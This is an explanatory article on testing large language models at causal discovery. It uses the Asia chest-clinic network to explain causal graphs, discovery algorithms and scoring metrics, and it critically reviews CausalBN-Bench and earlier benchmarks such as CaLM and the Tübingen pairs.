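# Testing large language models on causal discovery: why the range of tasks and the size of the network matter

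## Causal graphs and the task of discovering them

Causal discovery is the task of working out which variables in a system cause which others. Researchers can test this directly with an experiment, in which they change one variable and watch the rest. Experiments are often too expensive, and sometimes impossible, so over the past three decades statisticians and computer scientists have built methods that work from observation alone. These methods usually produce a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

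More recently, researchers have turned to large language models for the same task. These programs, which have learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, can be used to judge whether smoking causes lung cancer or to propose a whole causal graph. Most tests of this ability ask about two variables at a time or use small networks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalBN-Bench*, object that real causes form networks, and that a proper test needs several kinds of question and networks of several sizes. A small medical example introduces nearly all the terms needed to evaluate that claim.

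### The Asia network

*Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) introduces a fictional chest clinic to illustrate calculations in expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. A patient arrives short of breath. The cause may be tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, a combination of these, or none of them. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and bronchitis. An X-ray can detect tuberculosis and lung cancer but cannot tell them apart.

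The graph in this example has eight nodes, each a yes/no variable: visit to Asia, smoking, tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, X-ray, breathlessness, and a bookkeeping variable, "either disease", which is yes when the patient has tuberculosis, lung cancer or both. Eight arrows, or edges, connect the nodes. The probabilities below are the 1988 values, which Højsgaard (2020) reproduces in *Bayesian networks in R with the gRain package*.

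| Edge | Probability of the effect |
|---|---|
| Visit to Asia → tuberculosis | 5% after a visit, 1% otherwise |
| Smoking → lung cancer | 10% in smokers, 1% in others |
| Smoking → bronchitis | 60% in smokers, 30% in others |
| Tuberculosis → either disease | certain |
| Lung cancer → either disease | certain |
| Either disease → X-ray | abnormal in 98% with either disease, 5% without |
| Either disease → breathlessness | 70% with either disease and no bronchitis, 10% with neither |
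| Bronchitis → breathlessness | 80% with bronchitis alone, 90% with both |

An edge in a causal graph marks a direct cause. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains this with an imaginary experiment in which every other variable in the graph is held fixed. If someone forces the cause to vary, the effect varies with it, but forcing the effect to vary does not change the cause. For example, making people smoke would give more of them bronchitis, but giving people bronchitis would not make more of them smoke.

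Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are on the list. Smoking is an indirect cause of an abnormal X-ray, through lung cancer and then "either disease". If "either disease" is removed from the list, lung cancer becomes a direct cause of the X-ray result, although nothing about any patient has changed. Such a diagram is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

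A graph with probabilities attached is a Bayesian network. The probability of any complete description of a patient is a product with one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes:

p(all eight) = p(visit) · p(smoking) · p(tuberculosis | visit) · p(lung cancer | smoking) · p(bronchitis | smoking) · p(either | tuberculosis, lung cancer) · p(X-ray | either) · p(breathlessness | either, bronchitis)

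The factors need 18 numbers in total, while a plain table of the 256 possible patients would need 255. The same product can be used to generate simulated patients. A computer draws "visit" and "smoking" at random, then draws each remaining variable from the row that matches its causes. Repeating this a few thousand times produces a dataset. None of this makes the arrows causal, though. Glymour and colleagues point out that a directed graph can be merely a compact way of writing down a probability distribution, and that a causal reading adds a claim about what happens when variables are forced to change.

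### Chains, common causes and colliders

Causal graphs are useful for discovery because they imply which variables should be correlated (statistically dependent, for whatever reason) and which should not.

In the chain visit to Asia → tuberculosis → either disease → X-ray, the first and last variables are dependent, so patients who have visited Asia are slightly more likely than others to have an abnormal X-ray. This difference disappears among patients without tuberculosis, because the visit affects the X-ray only through tuberculosis.

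Smoking is a common cause of lung cancer and bronchitis, with an arrow to each. In Højsgaard's figures, 45% of all patients have bronchitis, compared with 57% of lung cancer patients, as calculated from the joint probabilities. The two diseases are correlated even though neither causes the other. Among smokers, 60% have bronchitis whether or not they have lung cancer, so holding the common cause fixed removes the correlation.

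A collider behaves the opposite way. "Either disease" is a collider because the arrows from tuberculosis and lung cancer meet there. Across the whole clinic those two diseases are independent, and 5.5% of patients have lung cancer whether or not they have tuberculosis. Among patients for whom "either disease" is yes, about 85% have lung cancer. That probability drops back to 5.5% if a patient is found to have tuberculosis and rises to 100% if tests rule tuberculosis out. Holding a collider fixed therefore creates a correlation between its causes, and selecting patients by one of its effects, such as an abnormal X-ray, creates a weaker one.

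These cases combine into one rule. A path is any run of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Given some set of variables held fixed, a path lets dependence through if

- no variable on it that is not a collider belongs to the set, and
- every collider on it belongs to the set or has an effect, direct or indirect, that does.

Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them lets dependence through, and d-separated otherwise. d-separation implies independence.

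Under this rule, 22 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight variables are d-connected when nothing is held fixed. The other six match a visit to Asia or tuberculosis with smoking, lung cancer or bronchitis. In 18 of the 22 d-connected pairs, one variable causes the other, directly or indirectly. The remaining four, such as X-ray and breathlessness, are correlated only because of common causes. Only eight pairs have an edge between them. Removing the arrowheads from those edges leaves the skeleton, which shows which variables are directly linked but not the direction of the links.

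On one small graph, the correct answer is yes for 22 pairs of variables when the question is "are these two correlated?", 18 when it is "does one of these cause the other?", and 8 when it is "are these two directly linked?" Always answering yes would therefore be right 79%, 64% and 29% of the time, so scores on the three questions can't be compared without adjusting for these differences.

### Working from measurements

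Suppose the clinic has a spreadsheet with one row per patient and one column per variable. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by linking all 28 pairs of variables, then tests for independence and deletes links. It deletes the link between visit to Asia and smoking at once, and the link between lung cancer and bronchitis when it holds smoking fixed. PC repeats this with larger and larger sets of fixed variables, and the remaining links are its estimate of the skeleton. It then looks for colliders. Tuberculosis and lung cancer have no link to each other but share a neighbour, "either disease", and PC did not need to hold that neighbour fixed to separate them. "Either disease" must therefore be a collider, with both arrows pointing into it. The link from "either disease" to the X-ray must then point towards the X-ray, since the reverse would make further colliders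 that the tests rule out. In Asia, the links between visit and tuberculosis, smoking and lung cancer, and smoking and bronchitis stay unoriented, because other graphs with some of these arrows reversed imply exactly the same independences (such graphs are Markov equivalent).

Greedy equivalence search (GES) instead starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that most improves a score, which typically rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. When no addition improves the score, it removes edges for as long as removal does. With unlimited data, GES and PC arrive at the same set of graphs under nearly the same assumptions. LiNGAM (for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model") assumes that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random disturbance, and that the disturbances do not follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, regressing an effect on its cause leaves a residual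 that is independent of the cause, while regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the effect but still depends on it. LiNGAM can therefore find the causal direction even between just two variables, which PC's independence tests cannot do. Its linear equations suit continuous measurements, not yes/no variables like Asia's.

All three are in current use. *Advanced analysis of formulation parameters governing encapsulation efficiency*, a drug-delivery study from July 2026, ran them side by side, treated the resulting edges as candidate mechanisms, and was cautious about any edge that depended on the choice of method. Both precautions are sensible because PC is guaranteed to reach the right set of graphs only with large samples, no unmeasured common causes, and faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

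Asia violates the last condition. Tuberculosis and lung cancer together fully determine "either disease", so once both are known, a test will find it independent of the X-ray and PC will delete a true edge. bnlearn's *Asia (synthetic) data set by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* warns that standard learning algorithms cannot recover the network's true structure because of this variable. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, report that a method relying on a language model alone does much better than PC on Asia, but part of that advantage may come from this variable.

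### Working from names

The most common way to test a language model on this task is a names-only prompt, which gives the model a list of variables ("visit to Asia, smoking, tuberculosis...") and a question about causes, but no patient records. Ma (2024) notes in *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* that traditional methods rely solely on data values, while a language model can also use variable names and the context of the problem. The model's answer to a names-only prompt comes from what it learned in training, from textbooks and articles that discuss smoking and cancer, and perhaps from copies of the published network itself.

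PC and the language model rely on different evidence. Renaming the columns V1 to V8 would not change PC's graph, but it would leave the language model with no information to use. Replacing the records with those of a clinic where smokers get no more bronchitis than anyone else would change PC's graph, given enough patients, but not the language model's answer, which is based only on the names.

Data and background knowledge are each strong in places where the other is weak. For two correlated variables X and Y, as Srivastava and colleagues note, the factorisations P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y) fit the observations equally well, so without further assumptions no amount of observational data can distinguish X → Y from Y → X. But anyone who has read some medicine knows that smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. Background knowledge also helps with rare events. Only 1% of the clinic's patients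 have been to Asia, so a sample of 500, the smallest that Zhou and colleagues draw from each network, contains about five travellers and, on average, 0.25 cases of tuberculosis among them. No statistical test could reliably find the edge from travel to tuberculosis in 500 rows, but a language model trained on text about tuberculosis can identify it without any of them.

Methods that use data have the advantage where nobody has yet written the answer down. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that influence when the plant *Arabidopsis* flowers, using expression levels of 21,326 genes in just 47 samples. The search ran PC on 100 random half-samples and ranked genes by how consistently they showed a large estimated effect. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering time. Experimenters could obtain viable mutants for nine of the others, and four of those nine genes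 also affected flowering time. A language model given only the gene names might have produced the five known genes, but it could have identified the four new ones only by analogy with better-studied genes, if at all.

### Where the reference graphs come from

Researchers mark an answer against a reference graph, which they treat as correct. Most work on language models takes this graph from the *Bayesian Network Repository*, a public collection that accompanies Marco Scutari's bnlearn software. Its networks come from research papers, textbooks, the examples shipped with commercial software and an older repository at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The smallest, Cancer and Earthquake, have five nodes and four edges each. Asia has eight nodes and eight edges, Alarm has 37 and 46, Pathfinder has 109 and 195, and the largest version of Munin has 1,041 and 1,397. Zhou and colleagues used fifteen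 of these networks, ranging in size from Cancer to Pathfinder.

They call them "real-world" datasets, but the term fits the subjects better than the graphs or the data. Several of the larger networks began as decision-support systems in fields such as medicine, agriculture and weather forecasting. Experts drew most of the graphs, or authors devised them for teaching, and a computer usually generates the data by the method described above. *Asia*, in the documentation of another statistics package, MultiBUGS, describes the chest clinic as "fictitious". *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) classes the repository's datasets as "pseudo-real", meaning that they imitate real ones while keeping a known graph and control over how the data are generated.

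Sachs, a network of eleven proteins in human cells, has the best claim to the stronger label because it is based on laboratory measurements under various chemical treatments. Its reference graph is still an expert's model. According to Glymour and colleagues, reanalyses of the measurements have generally failed to reproduce the graph, and published experimental results are inconsistent about some additional connections. Many evaluations do not use the measurements. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), for instance, simulated 5,000 observations at a time from Sachs, Asia and four other networks in the repository.

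Simulation is a reasonable compromise because, as *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) observes, complete causal knowledge of a real system is so hard to get that real datasets with many variables and a known causal graph are scarce. But it affects the two kinds of method differently. When PC works on simulated patients, the reference graph is exactly true because it generated the data. A language model working from variable names is compared with one group's drawing of the subject, including that group's conventions. A competent doctor asked to sketch the causes of breathlessness would probably never think of a node called "either disease", and would be marked down for drawing arrows straight from lung cancer to its symptoms.

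### Scoring a predicted graph

Suppose a model receives the names of Asia's eight variables and returns ten edges. Six are correct, matching every true edge except the two that leave "either disease". The model reverses one of those two, drawing it from X-ray to "either disease", and omits the other, which runs from "either disease" to breathlessness. It also adds three false edges into breathlessness, from smoking, tuberculosis and lung cancer.

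Precision is the share of predicted edges that are right, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true edges that the model found, 6 of 8, or 0.75. A model can push recall up by drawing arrows everywhere, and precision up by drawing only the one or two it is surest of, so evaluations commonly report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

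When the two figures are far apart, the harmonic mean is closer to the lower one than an ordinary average is. All three measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn the predicted graph into the reference graph. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, define it equivalently as the number of pairs of variables for which the edge differs between the two graphs. The example needs three deletions, one reversal and one addition, so its SHD is 5. Lower is better, and a perfect graph scores 0. The reversed edge adds one to the SHD, the same as a superfluous edge, but it lowers F1 in two ways because it counts as both a wrong prediction and a missed true edge.

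The three superfluous arrows run from smoking, tuberculosis and lung cancer to breathlessness. In the Asia network, all three do cause breathlessness, but only indirectly, so the arrows count as errors and lower precision from 0.86 to 0.60. If the same model had been asked separately whether each one causes breathlessness, it would have earned full marks for answering yes.

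## What earlier evaluations tested and the case against them

Researchers have asked language models very different questions to test causal discovery, and their prompts differ in how much of the answer they contain.

### What the models were asked

The simplest questions concern two events. In CaLM, a benchmark that Chen, Peng and colleagues introduced in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the model reads that lava flowed from a volcano and chooses whether the likelier cause is that the volcano erupted or that it was dormant. In a variant, it reads a sentence and decides whether one event in it caused another. In one example, security services had arrested a general who was involved in a coup attempt. The official answer is that the general's involvement did not cause the arrest, which many readers would dispute.

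Other CaLM questions give the causal graph in the prompt. For example, given that A causes B, B causes C, B causes D and D causes E, the model must say whether C and D have a direct causal link, which they do not. Chen and colleagues also classify these questions as causal discovery, but the prompt contains the whole graph, so the model has nothing to discover. The questions test the useful but different skill of reading a graph.

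CaLM's correlation questions form a separate category and include numerical probabilities. In one, borrowed from an earlier benchmark called CLadder, a husband sets an alarm with probability 74%. The probability that he sets it and it rings is 51%, and the probability that he doesn't set it and it rings is 9%. The model is asked whether the alarm is less likely to ring when he has set it. The answer is no, because the alarm has a 69% chance of ringing when he sets it (51/74) and a 35% chance when he doesn't (9/26). A model can get this right by arithmetic, without knowing anything about husbands or alarm clocks.

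Corr2Cause, by Jin and others, uses letters instead of meaningful variable names. Its prompts list which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must work out what follows about causes. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, suspect that people would also fail at this, even with a few variables, unless they knew the underlying algorithm.

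Some studies do ask for a whole graph. Jiralerspong and others explore a network outwards from one variable to the next, so the number of queries grows linearly with the number of variables rather than quadratically. The benchmark *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín-Diz, 2025) collects 35 graphs from public repositories and academic papers and compares several ways of getting a language model to construct them. *CausalGraph2LLM* instead gives the model an encoded graph to reason over.

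### How many variables they used

The fullest list of this work is in an appendix to CausalBN-Bench, where Zhou and colleagues tabulate 23 earlier studies. For each they give the number of variables, the contents of the prompt and, in most cases, the number of models. Grouped by the largest graph each study used, the list looks like this:

| Variables in the largest graph | Studies |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 7 |
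| 11 to 25 | 5 |
| 26 to 50 | 5 |
| More than 50 | 2 |
| Not stated | 4 |

Of the 19 studies that state a network size, 12 test networks of at most 25 variables, and the median is 20. Only CARL-GT, with 51 variables, and CausalGraphBench, with 222, go beyond 50.

Individual entries are less reliable than the totals suggest. The table gives CaLM's size as 9 variables, but one of the sample graphs that Chen and colleagues print has 11, labelled A to K, and many of CaLM's questions involve just two events and no graph. For *Causal Parrots*, a 2023 paper by Zečević and others, the table gives 2 to 10 variables. *Causality for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, gives a similar range, describing that paper's common-sense test as 20 questions with chains of 3 to 10 variables.

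A bigger problem is that the sizes measure different things. In CausalGraphBench, the model has to find the causal links among 222 variables, whereas in CausalGraph2LLM it is given a graph of 20 to 37 variables with the links already drawn. A model might handle a given graph of 37 variables and still be unable to work out the causal links itself.

The column on prompts has a similar weakness. It lists 17 of the 23 studies as giving the model only variable names, and the other six as adding background knowledge. But the 17 include Corr2Cause, whose prompts consist largely of statements about independence, and CLadder and CaLM, whose prompts often state a graph and probabilities. None of the three is a names-only test, in which a model judges causes from what it already knows about variables such as smoking or tuberculosis.

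### The design of CausalBN-Bench

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) posted their benchmark in April 2024 as *CausalBench*. They later renamed it CausalBN-Bench, and *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* accepted it under that name in 2026. The new name distinguishes it from other benchmarks called CausalBench. A catalogue, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), lists two benchmarks by that name, with this one as "CausalBench (2)". The other, Wang's *CausalBench* (2024), has more than 60,000 problems in text, mathematics and code. They test reasoning about a given scenario, from cause to effect or from effect to cause, with or without an intervention, rather than the recovery of a network. A third CausalBench concerns gene networks inferred from single-cell experiments and involves no language models.

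CausalBN-Bench uses fifteen networks from the bnlearn repository. Five are small (5 to 11 variables), six are medium (20 to 48), and three are large: Hailfinder (weather forecasting, 56 variables), Hepar II (liver disease, 70) and Win95PTS (printer faults in Windows 95, 76). Pathfinder, with 109 variables, is the only network in the fourth and largest size category.

The benchmark has three main tasks, which follow roughly the order in which the PC algorithm works:

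- **Correlation.** The model says whether two variables are related. The answer key separates "direct" correlation, meaning that the pair shares an edge, from "indirect" correlation, meaning that the pair is d-connected with nothing held fixed but has no edge.
- **Skeleton.** The model says whether two variables are directly related, or whether they are related given some third variable.
- **Causality.** The model says whether one variable causes the other. A second set of questions asks about specific structures, such as whether the two share a common cause or a common effect.

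All the questions are yes-or-no questions. For causality, Zhou and colleagues ask about each direction separately, which means 20 questions for the five variables of Cancer and 5,700 for the 76 of Win95PTS. They then turn the answers into a graph and score it. Although they criticize pairwise testing, they too build CausalBN-Bench from pairwise questions. Unlike most earlier tests, it covers every pair in a network and scores the result as a whole.

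Another task uses chains of letters, starting with "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" and adding one link at a time until the chain reaches Z. The models did well on long chains, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of strong reasoning. However, the correct answer to all 24 questions in their published list is yes, so a model that always answered yes would get full marks.

The prompts come in four formats. The first contains only variable names, the second adds background knowledge about each variable from Wikipedia and other encyclopedias, the third adds simulated records instead, and the fourth adds both. A model may interpret "Asia" as the continent, so the benchmark also has clearer versions of the names, such as "Visiting to Asia". The records are entered as blocks of numbers, typically 500 samples in five instalments, and only the GPT models could process them. When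 comparing formats, Zhou and colleagues also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) if they had to run them themselves, because it would have taken too long.

The evaluation covered 19 models. The main text names four from the BERT family, eleven open models from the LLaMA, OPT, InternLM and Falcon families, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. An appendix adds GPT-2. The models' age is the main reason to date the results carefully. BERT was released in 2018, and its designers built it to fill in missing words, not to answer questions. The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, came out in November 2023. The journal version is dated 2026, and by the end of that year every model tested was at least three years old.

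The mixture of models also affects the averages. Zhou and colleagues report that the BERT models and the smallest OPT model failed to recognise prompts and gave invalid output, but the average scores for correlation include those models. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do even in 2023, and the separate figures for the GPT models are more informative.

### The argument for varied tasks and sizes

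Zhou and colleagues do not set out their case in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Most tests ask pairwise questions and use few variables.
2. Success on pairs does not imply success on a network.
3. Tasks of graded difficulty show which ability is missing.
4. Small networks overstate ability.

Therefore, judging a model's causal ability requires varied tasks and networks of varied size.

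The gap between results on pairs and results on networks arises partly because true edges make up a smaller share of the possible edges in a large network. Suppose a model answers "does A directly cause B?" correctly 95% of the time, whether or not there is an edge. Cancer has 4 edges among its 20 ordered pairs, so the model would find 3.8 of them on average and wrongly add 0.8, for a precision (the share of its proposed edges that are correct) of about 0.83. Win95PTS has 112 edges among 5,700 ordered pairs. With the same 95% accuracy, the model would find about 106 of them and wrongly add about 279, for a precision of 0.28.

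This also shows one way small networks make a model look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the models themselves reach a limit at around 50 variables, which a test that stops at 20 can't reveal. But in the example above, the model's graph gets much worse as the network grows, even though its accuracy per question never changes. A fall in F1 with size is therefore not enough to establish a limit on ability.

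Graded tasks can show where a model fails. A model that can tell which variables are linked but not which way the arrows point has trouble with direction, while one that can't tell which variables are correlated has a more basic problem. A score for the finished graph would hide this difference. But the tasks have to measure different things and get harder in the expected order, and it is doubtful that CausalBN-Bench does either. By its own definitions, a "direct correlation" is the same as an edge in the skeleton, so part of the correlation task has the same answers as part of the skeleton task. In the 2024 version, Zhou and colleagues also reported that the skeleton task, which was meant to be the middle step, was the easiest of the three.

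The conclusion also depends on what "causal ability" means. Someone asking about a single link, such as whether a drug could be causing a symptom, needs to know how well a model judges pairs of variables, not how well it performs on a 76-variable network. The argument is much stronger for someone who wants a model to draft a whole causal graph, which is the use Zhou and colleagues have in mind.

### Were earlier tests really so narrow?

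Zhou and colleagues wrote that existing evaluations used no more than 20 variables. This was largely right in April 2024, though overstated even then. The first version of their table listed twelve studies, eleven with a stated size. Nine of those eleven used 20 variables or fewer, but one reached 37 and another reached 40.

The journal version repeats the mistake with larger numbers. It gives 51 variables as the limit of existing evaluations, but a few pages later its table lists CausalGraphBench at 222. It also still describes its own range, up to 109 variables, as far beyond anything in earlier work, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the same appendix that CausalGraphBench includes larger networks than theirs.

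Their results also don't reach 109 variables, because they left out Pathfinder after the models did so badly on it. The largest network with reported scores is Win95PTS, at 76 variables. They also tried two larger networks, Munin1 and Neuro, and left those out for the same reason. This is sensible if the aim is to rank models, since models that all score very low are hard to tell apart. It fits less well with their stated aim of showing the upper limit of what models can do. They say that ability drops sharply beyond the size of Win95PTS, but they publish no scores that show how sharply. Their evidence on networks above 50 variables comes from three networks, each about a different subject.

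The claim that most tests are pairwise has less support than the claim about size, because the table has no column for the type of question. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of evaluations looked only at pairwise causes, and cited three studies. In the journal version, they wrote instead that most studies concentrate on pairwise causes and whole graphs, and neglect simpler questions about correlation. That description is fairer, and their own literature review supports it, since it includes several attempts at whole-graph discovery. But it also changes the premise, because if many studies already ask for whole graphs, the field's main fault can't be that it tests only pairs.

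Earlier evaluations also covered a variety of tasks. CaLM has 126,334 questions across 46 causal tasks in English and Chinese, and Chen and colleagues ran it on 28 models, nine more than in CausalBN-Bench, but it lacks large networks. CausalGraphBench includes large networks but has only one main task, constructing the graph. No benchmark in the table clearly tests several kinds of question on the same set of published networks, ranging from very small to fairly large. This combination is what makes CausalBN-Bench new, and the first premise is defensible if it is limited to the claim that earlier tests lacked it.

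### What else a good test would need

Yang and colleagues, a group of statisticians at Oxford, reviewed 39 datasets and tasks that researchers had used to assess causal reasoning in language models, and reached some of the same conclusions as Zhou and colleagues. They also object to judging the edges of a graph one pair at a time. They point out that people can think about more than two variables at once, and that a pairwise question often leaves it unclear whether an indirect cause counts. Asking about all the variables together would reduce this ambiguity.

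This objection also applies to CausalBN-Bench. One of its questions is "Does Var. A cause Var. B?", and Zhou and colleagues score the resulting graph by structural Hamming distance, which counts every indirect cause as an edge to delete.

Yang and colleagues end with four criteria, which they call desirable but not all strictly necessary. CausalBN-Bench does poorly against them:

| A benchmark should be | Meaning | CausalBN-Bench |
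|---|---|---|
| Causal | Questions involve interventions or what would have happened otherwise | Questions concern the structure of a graph, and one of the three tasks is about correlation |
| Open-ended | The model does not pick from a fixed list | Answers are yes or no |
| Scalable | Complexity increases step by step within the same causal structure | Size varies widely, but each size is a different network on a different subject |
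| Non-retrievable | The model cannot look the answer up in its memory | The main tasks use published networks |

The first criterion is debatable for a test of discovery. Finding a causal graph and using it to predict the effect of an intervention are separate tasks, and a benchmark may reasonably test only the former. Yes/no answers also have an advantage, because a program can mark thousands of them without interpreting prose.

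The last two matter more for Zhou and colleagues' case. Yang and colleagues want to add one variable at a time. They argue that if a machine had learned a method for working out causes, an extra variable should make no difference, at least within the limits of its capacity. Comparing Cancer with Win95PTS is a much cruder experiment because the subject also changes, from lung disease to printers. The letter chains are closer to what Yang and colleagues describe, and they praise a similar task in *Causal Parrots*, but every answer in the list is yes, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes.

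A more serious gap is that none of the four premises covers retrieval. A model that had memorised the bnlearn networks could do well on all three tasks at every network size, so varying the tasks and sizes alone would not expose it. Yang and colleagues recommend fictional or uninformative settings for this reason, although such a test cannot draw on the background knowledge that makes a language model useful for causal discovery.

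Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 address parts of this list. Babakov and colleagues added larger graphs and examined how a model's earlier exposure to a graph affects its answers. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) applies their exposure check to six networks. It bases its main conclusions on five and reports Sachs as a side result because the models could recall so many of its variable names.

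*NoisyCausal* (2026) uses passages of text instead of variable names. The model extracts the variables and edges from each passage, and the researchers vary the amount of misleading or missing information. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4 scored an F1 above 0.85 when the text was clean, and smaller LLaMA models got much worse as the noise increased. This is closer to careful reading than to discovery, since the passage describes the situation, but it allows the difficulty to change while the kind of task stays the same.

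*CauSciBench* (2025) combines problems from published research papers with synthetic ones. It covers a later stage of the work, in which the researcher chooses variables and a method and then estimates the size of an effect. Meanwhile, statisticians who work from measurements have been building alternatives to the old expert-drawn networks. *CausalArena*, a benchmark from September 2026, cites CausalRivers, which uses real-world time series, and causalAssembly, which generates realistic data from industrial production.

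## Asking about two variables at a time

Researchers have used the same name for several different questions about two variables. In Ma's survey, for example, "pairwise causal discovery" covers both which of two variables is the cause and whether they have a causal link at all. A third question, whether the link is direct, is the one that matters for drawing a causal graph.

### Three questions about smoking and breathlessness

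In the Asia network, smoking affects breathlessness only through lung cancer and bronchitis, so there is no arrow from smoking to breathlessness. The 1988 probabilities imply that 55% of the clinic's smokers are short of breath, compared with 32% of non-smokers. But smoking makes no further difference once the diseases are known. Among patients who have bronchitis but not lung cancer or tuberculosis, 80% are breathless whether they smoke or not.

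The right answer therefore depends on the question, and so does the score that a model could get without knowing anything:

| Question | Answer for smoking and breathlessness | Score from random guessing | Score in Asia from always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the two causes the other? | Smoking | 50% | does not apply |
| Does the first cause the second, by any route? | Yes | 50% | 68% |
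| Does the first cause the second directly? | No | 50% | 86% |

In the last two rows, each direction is a separate question, so eight variables give 56 questions. The correct answer is yes for 18 of them in the second row and 8 in the third. Always answering no is even more accurate in larger networks. Munin1, a network of 186 variables about electrical tests of muscles, has 273 edges among 34,410 ordered pairs, so a model that never proposed an edge would be right 99.2% of the time. Researchers therefore report precision and recall for the third question. A model that guesses at random has an expected precision equal to the share of pairs that have an edge, which is 14% in Asia and 0.8% in Munin1.

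The answer to the third question also depends on which other variables are in the graph, so a prompt that leaves them out has no fixed answer.

### The Tübingen pairs

The best-known pairwise results concern which of two variables causes the other. In 2016 Mooij and others published the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of measurements for 108 pairs of variables, to test statistical methods. The first pair is altitude and temperature. Every pair consists of a cause and its effect, so a method only has to find the direction, and guessing would be right half the time.

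Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan, in their 2023 paper *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave language models the variable names without the measurements. In the scores Ma collects, the original GPT-3 models and their first revisions got 48% to 51%, no better than guessing. The next revision, text-davinci-002, got 79%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 81%. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got up to 96%, and reproduces the result. GPT-4's top score is higher than that of the best methods that work from measurements, although the model and those methods use different kinds of evidence.

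In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) investigated where such answers come from by replacing the variable names with invented words such as "bryoto" in some trials and removing the data in others. Accuracy depended mainly on the names and the context, and the models used the numbers only for limited calculations of correlation. Cai and colleagues also shuffled the order of the variables, because they noticed that models tend to assume the first one listed causes the second.

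Extra training can improve pairwise answers. In a separate test by the same group, which Ma also reports, training on examples generated with a LiNGAM model raised the small model Mistral 7B's score from 75% to 90%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82% on that test.

### Nerves and pain

Tu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Causal-Discovery Performance of ChatGPT in the context of Neuropathic Pain Diagnosis*, asked ChatGPT whether a causal link existed, and the result was much worse. Their pairs came from the graph behind *Neuropathic Pain Diagnosis Simulator for Causal Discovery Algorithm Evaluation* (2019). In that graph, injuries, mostly to spinal discs and ligaments, stop particular nerves from working properly, and the faulty nerves cause discomfort in particular parts of the body. Tu and colleagues drew 50 true and 50 false pairs from more than 10,000 possible pairs. For each pair, ChatGPT had to say whether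 "X causes Y" was true or false.

ChatGPT accepted 6 of the 50 true pairs and none of the false ones, so its precision was perfect and its recall was 0.12. It answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for always answering "false". Its answers were also unstable. Tu and colleagues list 18 true pairs that they tested on two different days, and ChatGPT accepted five of them on the first day and none on the second. They counted the first day's answers for these pairs, so five of the six true pairs it was credited with accepting were ones it did not accept again.

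The test itself accounts for some of this. Many questions named body parts in Swedish, and some of the reference answers are surprising. According to one, a damaged nerve root on the right side of the lower back causes a headache at the back of the head on the left side.

Kıcıman and others used pairs from the same graph, but in a multiple-choice format. In Ma's table, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 71% and GPT-4 scores 78%, or 84% with encouraging language in the prompt. The models changed as well as the format, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the format alone. But ChatGPT's main error in the first test was answering "false" to nearly everything, which it couldn't do if it had to choose between two causal statements.

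### The "causal parrots" objection

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs does not show that a language model is inferring causes. A model can learn from Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, a fact that a scientist can discover by taking measurements in many places. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to predict that text.

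Zečević and colleagues also question the dataset. Mooij and others wrote that they "do not guarantee that all provided ground truths are correct". Zečević and colleagues point to pair 85, which links the week of a measurement, from 1 to 14, with the protein content of cows' milk. They conclude that good scores on such pairs are meaningless.

The first point is sound, because the models never saw the measurements. The second is weaker, because wrong labels would normally lower a model's score unless it had memorised the labels along with their mistakes. Pair 85 is also easy for anyone who knows that milk can't affect the calendar, which is real causal knowledge but has little to do with cows.

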